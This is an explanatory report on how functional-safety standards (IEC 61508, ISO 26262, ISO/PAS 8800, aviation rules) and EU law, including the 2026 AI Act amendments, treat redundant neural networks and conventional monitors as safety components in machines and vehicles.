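Under clause 7.4.3 of IEC 61508-2, two elements that each have a systematic capability (SC) of N, where N is 1, 2 or 3, can together count as SC N+1. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and a systematic fault in one must make the safety function fail only if the other also has a systematic fault. The gain is at most one level, however many elements the designer adds. Microchip's *Rationale* adds that designers may use an element in this way only once, so two pairs that have each reached SC 2 cannot combine to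 reach SC 3.

When elements have different grades, Reeve takes the lowest grade and adds one level. The table shows this rule applied to ordinary elements and then to AI components.

| Elements | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SC 2 and SC 2 | SC 3 | One level above each element |
| SC 2, SC 2 and SC 2 | SC 3 | The third element adds nothing |
| SC 1 and SC 2 | SC 2 | One level above the weaker element, but no better than the stronger one alone |
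| Two networks without a grade | None | The rule starts at SC 1 |
| A network without a grade and a monitor with SC 3 | SC 3 | The monitor earns it alone |

Combining networks that have no SC grade gives no credit, regardless of their number or diversity, because the rule has no SC 0 to start from. Each network must qualify for SC 1 by itself before a pair can reach SC 2.

Pairing a network with a fully qualified monitor doesn't gain a level, because the network has no grade to combine with the monitor's. But if the monitor can bring the machine to a safe state by itself, the engineer can leave the network out of the safety function and claim the monitor's SC 3. The network then needs no grade, provided it cannot interfere with the monitor.

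Systematic capability is one of three limits on the SIL. Reeve also checks hardware fault tolerance and the probability of failure, and the lowest of the three limits sets the SIL. In one of his examples, the hardware arrangement would allow SIL 4, but the elements together have only SC 3, so the subsystem reaches SIL 3.

These checks change the results for the warehouse vehicle in the previous section. The two networks with a pfd of 0.002 fall in the SIL 2 band, but without a grade they do not qualify for any SIL. The network with a monitor had a pfd of 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band. If only the monitor counts, the claim depends on the monitor's own pfd, which is 0.05 at 95% coverage and supports only SIL 1, even if the monitor has SC 3.

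Both calculations give the same expected number of collisions. The network's 1% miss rate now determines how often the monitor has to act, and a monitor that seldom has to act needs a lower SIL. An assessor will still want good evidence for that miss rate before accepting it in the calculation.

### What counts as sufficiently independent

Designers must justify independence with an analysis of common-cause failures. The likelihood that the elements interfere with each other, or that their surroundings disturb them, must be low compared with the SIL of the function. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* reproduces the standard's list of possible approaches: different ways of achieving the result, different types of equipment, no shared parts or services such as power supplies, and no shared operating, maintenance or test procedures.

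A monitor with its own laser scanner, computer and power supply fits this list well. Two camera networks with different architectures on different processors might also fit it on paper, but the list does not mention training data or labels, which seem to be the most important source of shared errors. In the warehouse example, 95% of the pair's joint misses would not occur if the networks were independent, so it would be hard to call the interference between them low compared with the target.

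Kenexis, a consultancy for the process industries, doubts the rule even for conventional equipment, disagreeing with experts who think diversity alone makes systematic failures unlikely. Identical devices get no higher level for being redundant. The designer must show that the devices themselves meet that level, through stricter development measures or a record of use. This would rule out credit for running three copies of one network.

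IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, seems to have moved away from the rule. In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, Ricque (2013) submitted a clause for discussion on a mailing list. The clause gave two devices with systematic capability (SC) N a combined SC N+1. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition defines systematic capability but does not use it in any requirement, and favours qualitative judgement, so the clause presumably came from a draft.

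### Splitting an integrity level in cars

Carmakers use a similar rule from the clause of ISO 26262-9 on tailoring the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). In ASIL decomposition, designers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and give them to independent elements, which may then have lower ASILs. They do this to reduce costs. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) points out that development to a lower ASIL usually takes less labour, time and tooling.

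Microchip lists the permitted combinations. QM stands for quality management, which means ordinary quality control without an ASIL.

| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels of the two elements always add up to the level of the original requirement. Two ASIL B elements can therefore meet an ASIL D requirement, a gain of two levels where IEC 61508 allows one. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Microchip's comparison by failure rate matches ASIL B and C with SIL 3 and ASIL D with SIL 4.

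According to Automotive SPIN, ASIL decomposition requires both elements to address the same safety goal and take on the same safe state. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) notes that if the elements are not sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original ASIL. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, adds that the method concerns only systematic failures and is not meant to lower the ASIL of hardware with respect to random failures. The paper also reports that some companies apply the method in ways that do not fully match its intent.

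For AI components without an ASIL, the result is the same as under IEC 61508. No permitted decomposition is QM + QM, so two such networks cannot together meet even an ASIL A requirement. A QM network can be paired with a monitor at every level, but the monitor must have the full original ASIL.

### An ASIL D function with an ASIL B monitor

Yang and Wang's monitor raises an alarm when a pedestrian detector breaks a formally written rule. They propose pairing a hard-to-verify AI component, responsible for an ASIL D function, with a monitor verified "to a lower level, e.g., ASIL B" and a verified way of reaching a safe state. They say this fits "perfectly" with ASIL decomposition.

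The table of permitted combinations shows when it would work:

| AI component | Monitor | Highest ASIL for the function |
|---|---|---|
| QM | B | B |
| A | B | C |
| B | B | D |
| QM | D | D |

An ASIL B monitor is enough for an ASIL D function only if the AI component itself meets ASIL B. Verifying the component is difficult, which is why Yang and Wang choose a monitor. If the component has no ASIL, the developers have to qualify the monitor to ASIL D, or the function reaches only ASIL B.

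A second problem would remain even if both elements had ASIL B, because each decomposed requirement has to achieve the safety goal independently of the other. The monitor has nothing to check when the detector fails to report a pedestrian, so it cannot prevent a collision by itself.

Yang and Wang also argue that the monitor provides the necessary diagnostic coverage, a measure that ISO 26262 defines for hardware faults. The monitor's high catch rate in simulation is useful evidence that it lowers risk, but does not show that it can replace the detector. A radar that triggers the brakes without using the camera's results would be a better candidate for the second element, because it could serve the same safety goal alone.

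### The automotive specification for AI

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI in road vehicles, leaves random hardware failures and ordinary systematic faults to ISO 26262. For the errors of trained models, it calls for developers to justify their choice of AI technology, define sufficient architectural and development measures, and argue that the combination is effective. Architectural measures can include redundant channels and monitors. The credit for each depends on the developers' argument and evidence, and there is no table that gives two weak elements together the credit of a stronger one.

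The British standards body BSI published a worked example by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The component is a camera network that detects traffic signs for an automated vehicle. From an analysis of how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, Hawkins derives requirements such as these:

- The network must detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
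- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
- It must meet a limit on false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

He then translates the requirements into a single target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and extends it to stated amounts of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage to the signs. The training data come from about 52,000 pictures taken on German roads. The developers remove signs that British roads don't have and add synthetic pictures of heavy rain. People who were not involved in development prepare the data for the final verification. Tests with artificial haze show that the chosen network meets its target up to a haze level of 0.5.

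The example uses elements of both routes. The vehicle has several parallel information channels, and the decision software combines the camera's results with data from the others. A conventional step before the network may reject pictures that are too dark or noisy, which can trigger a safe state. The developers must tell the vehicle's designers about any known weakness in the network so that the designers can add a safeguard. However, most of the evidence concerns the network itself.

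The test in the example should count signs as well as frames, because Hawkins is interested in the chance of missing any single sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, which is 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the errors are spread evenly, the network misses each sign in about three frames and detects it in the rest. But a network's errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the developers average the 95% over all signs, a network that never detects one stop sign in twenty could still pass.

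Hawkins's developers start from the weights of an automated truck's perception network. This saves training effort but does not carry over any safety credit. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Their survey also lists the safety effect of redundant AI models, such as ensembles, as a question research had not yet settled. A developer who wants credit for redundancy under ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has to measure its effect in the particular vehicle.

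### Rail, space and aviation

To avoid designing a new safety argument for every AI component, the EU research project SAFEXPLAIN planned a set of safety patterns (reusable architectures) for deep learning, each suited to a different usage level. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a project partner, described the patterns in 2024 as increasingly complex, to cover functions with different levels of criticality and fault tolerance. This matches the usage levels in TR 5469. A network that only supports diagnosis needs a simpler architecture than one that makes automated decisions inside a safety function.

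The project chose one case each from cars, railways and space, and the Spanish research centre Ikerlan was responsible for the railway case. Certification experts inside the consortium were to review the results, and the partners planned to hire outside experts for an independent assessment. A favourable review of a pattern would help a developer defend an architecture, but it would not certify a train. The ELEKTRA interlocking is not a precedent for certifying an AI component, because its monitor did not supervise a trained network.

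Aviation's rule for combining elements is stricter in one respect than the rules for cars. Development assurance levels run from A, the highest, to E. When a catastrophic failure can happen only if several independent elements all go wrong, SAE's ARP4754A allows designers to assign level A to one element or level B to two, and the others must be at least level C. A car's QM network can work beside an ASIL D monitor, but in an aircraft the monitored network would still need some development assurance, unless its designers could show that its errors cannot contribute to the catastrophe.

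Under 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a network could earn a level through "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. The research on runway detectors described earlier is part of this effort. EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network fully, and it suggests reducing the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard for AI in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324.

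In cars and aircraft, an external monitor fits into the existing rules more easily than a second network does, because designers can assess the monitor like other safety equipment. For a second network, they first have to develop a way to assess the networks themselves.

### Safety components in EU law

Two EU laws may apply to an AI component in a machine. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives providers of high-risk AI systems duties such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets safety requirements for machines. How each law applies depends largely on whether the AI is a "safety component".

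Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

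The European Commission explained the definition of a safety component in guidance that predates the July 2026 amendments. Whether a system fulfils a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends. One example is a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop, so a person detector made of redundant networks clearly qualifies. Supervising another system that performs a safety function also counts, as does detecting situations that may cause harm, so a learned monitor is a safety component too. A conventional monitor made of hand-written rules would normally fall outside the Act because it is not an AI system.

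A network that chooses a warehouse truck's speed to save time has no safety purpose, so it can qualify as a safety component only through the second half of the definition. In the Commission's example, lane assistance is a safety component even if the provider intends it for comfort, because it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. An AI system that controls lift doors also counts, even if its purpose is efficiency.

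It is unclear whether a conventional monitor changes this. The Commission excludes performance optimisation where a failure "would not directly lead to risks" to people or property, which favours the developer. If the truck's monitor stops it in time whatever speed the network chooses, a bad choice of speed leads to a stop, not an injury. However, the Commission counts lane assistance even though a driver can normally take back the wheel. Its examples are based on what a malfunction could cause and do not mention other safeguards.

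On the reading that best fits both points, a monitor can take the network outside the definition of a safety component only if it covers every hazard that the network's malfunctions could create. The truck's monitor covers collisions with obstacles that its scanner detects, but not a sharp turn that tips the load onto somebody, or hard braking that wears out the brakes the monitor needs. A developer who cannot show that the monitor covers such cases should assume that the network is still a safety component. The evidence needed to show this is much the same as for usage level D in TR 5469.

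### The 2026 amendments and their dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has changed which law matters for machines by amending the AI Act, the EU's aviation safety regulation and the Machinery Regulation. It became Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026).

Industrial AI was the most disputed part of the negotiations. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the Parliament wanted to remove all regulated products that contain AI safety components from the Act, including machinery, toys and medical devices. It argued that these sectors are already heavily regulated and that a second layer would duplicate work and add costs. The agreement removed machinery from the section of Annex I to which the high-risk duties apply directly.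 Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that the Commission now has until August 2028 to write AI-specific requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a supplementary law that the Commission adopts itself.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments are in force, and the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery |
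| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI systems embedded in the remaining regulated products |
| August 2028 | The Commission's deadline for the delegated act on AI in machinery |

The two dates for high-risk duties come from Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due on 2 August 2026. Caroli says this date was widely regarded as unworkable because the relevant standards were not yet final.

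An opinion piece in Social Europe calls the change dangerous. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI is meant to detect an imminent collision and brake, but it fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act would have required safeguards on data governance and quality management, but the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties.

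The gap is real, but it doesn't leave such a forklift unchecked. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, who wrote before the amendments, explain that the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an authorised independent assessor, to examine safety components that use machine learning. From January 2027, a manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

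- The notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's complete quality management system.
- The notified body examines each individual machine, which suits a one-off installation.

This requirement favours the monitor route more clearly than the AI Act does. The regulation's recitals call for third-party assessment where a safety component or a system with self-evolving behaviour is "ensuring safety functions". A person detector that stops the forklift ensures a safety function, whether it consists of one network or three. If a conventional monitor with its own sensors provides the protection, a network that only chooses the speed does not ensure a safety function. The manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the whole machine, but this requirement doesn't call for a notified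 body to assess the network. The manufacturer can probably retrain the network without repeating an examination, whereas a retrained person detector would differ from the sample that the notified body approved.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain because, as Locherer and colleagues note, neither regulation defines it. It could mean only systems that keep learning in service, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule does not cover a network with fixed weights. Locherer and colleagues apply the requirement to machine learning in general. Manufacturers who rely on the narrower meaning risk having to arrange an assessment late in a project, when notified bodies for AI may also be in short supply.

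The notified bodies lack an accepted method for judging trained components. Locherer and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit an assurance argument that supports precise claims about the model with evidence an assessor can check piece by piece. The claims would continue to be checked in service. For example, if a person detector missed detections in five successive frames, this would show that a claim no longer holds and would start an investigation.

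To count missed detections in service, however, the machine needs another source that shows when a person was there. A second camera network will miss some of the same people, so the count will be too low. An independent scanner can at least record every obstacle the detector did not report, and engineers can check the recordings to see which were people. Manufacturers who use redundant networks in the detector may therefore need an independent sensor as well, if only to show the notified body that their claims still hold.
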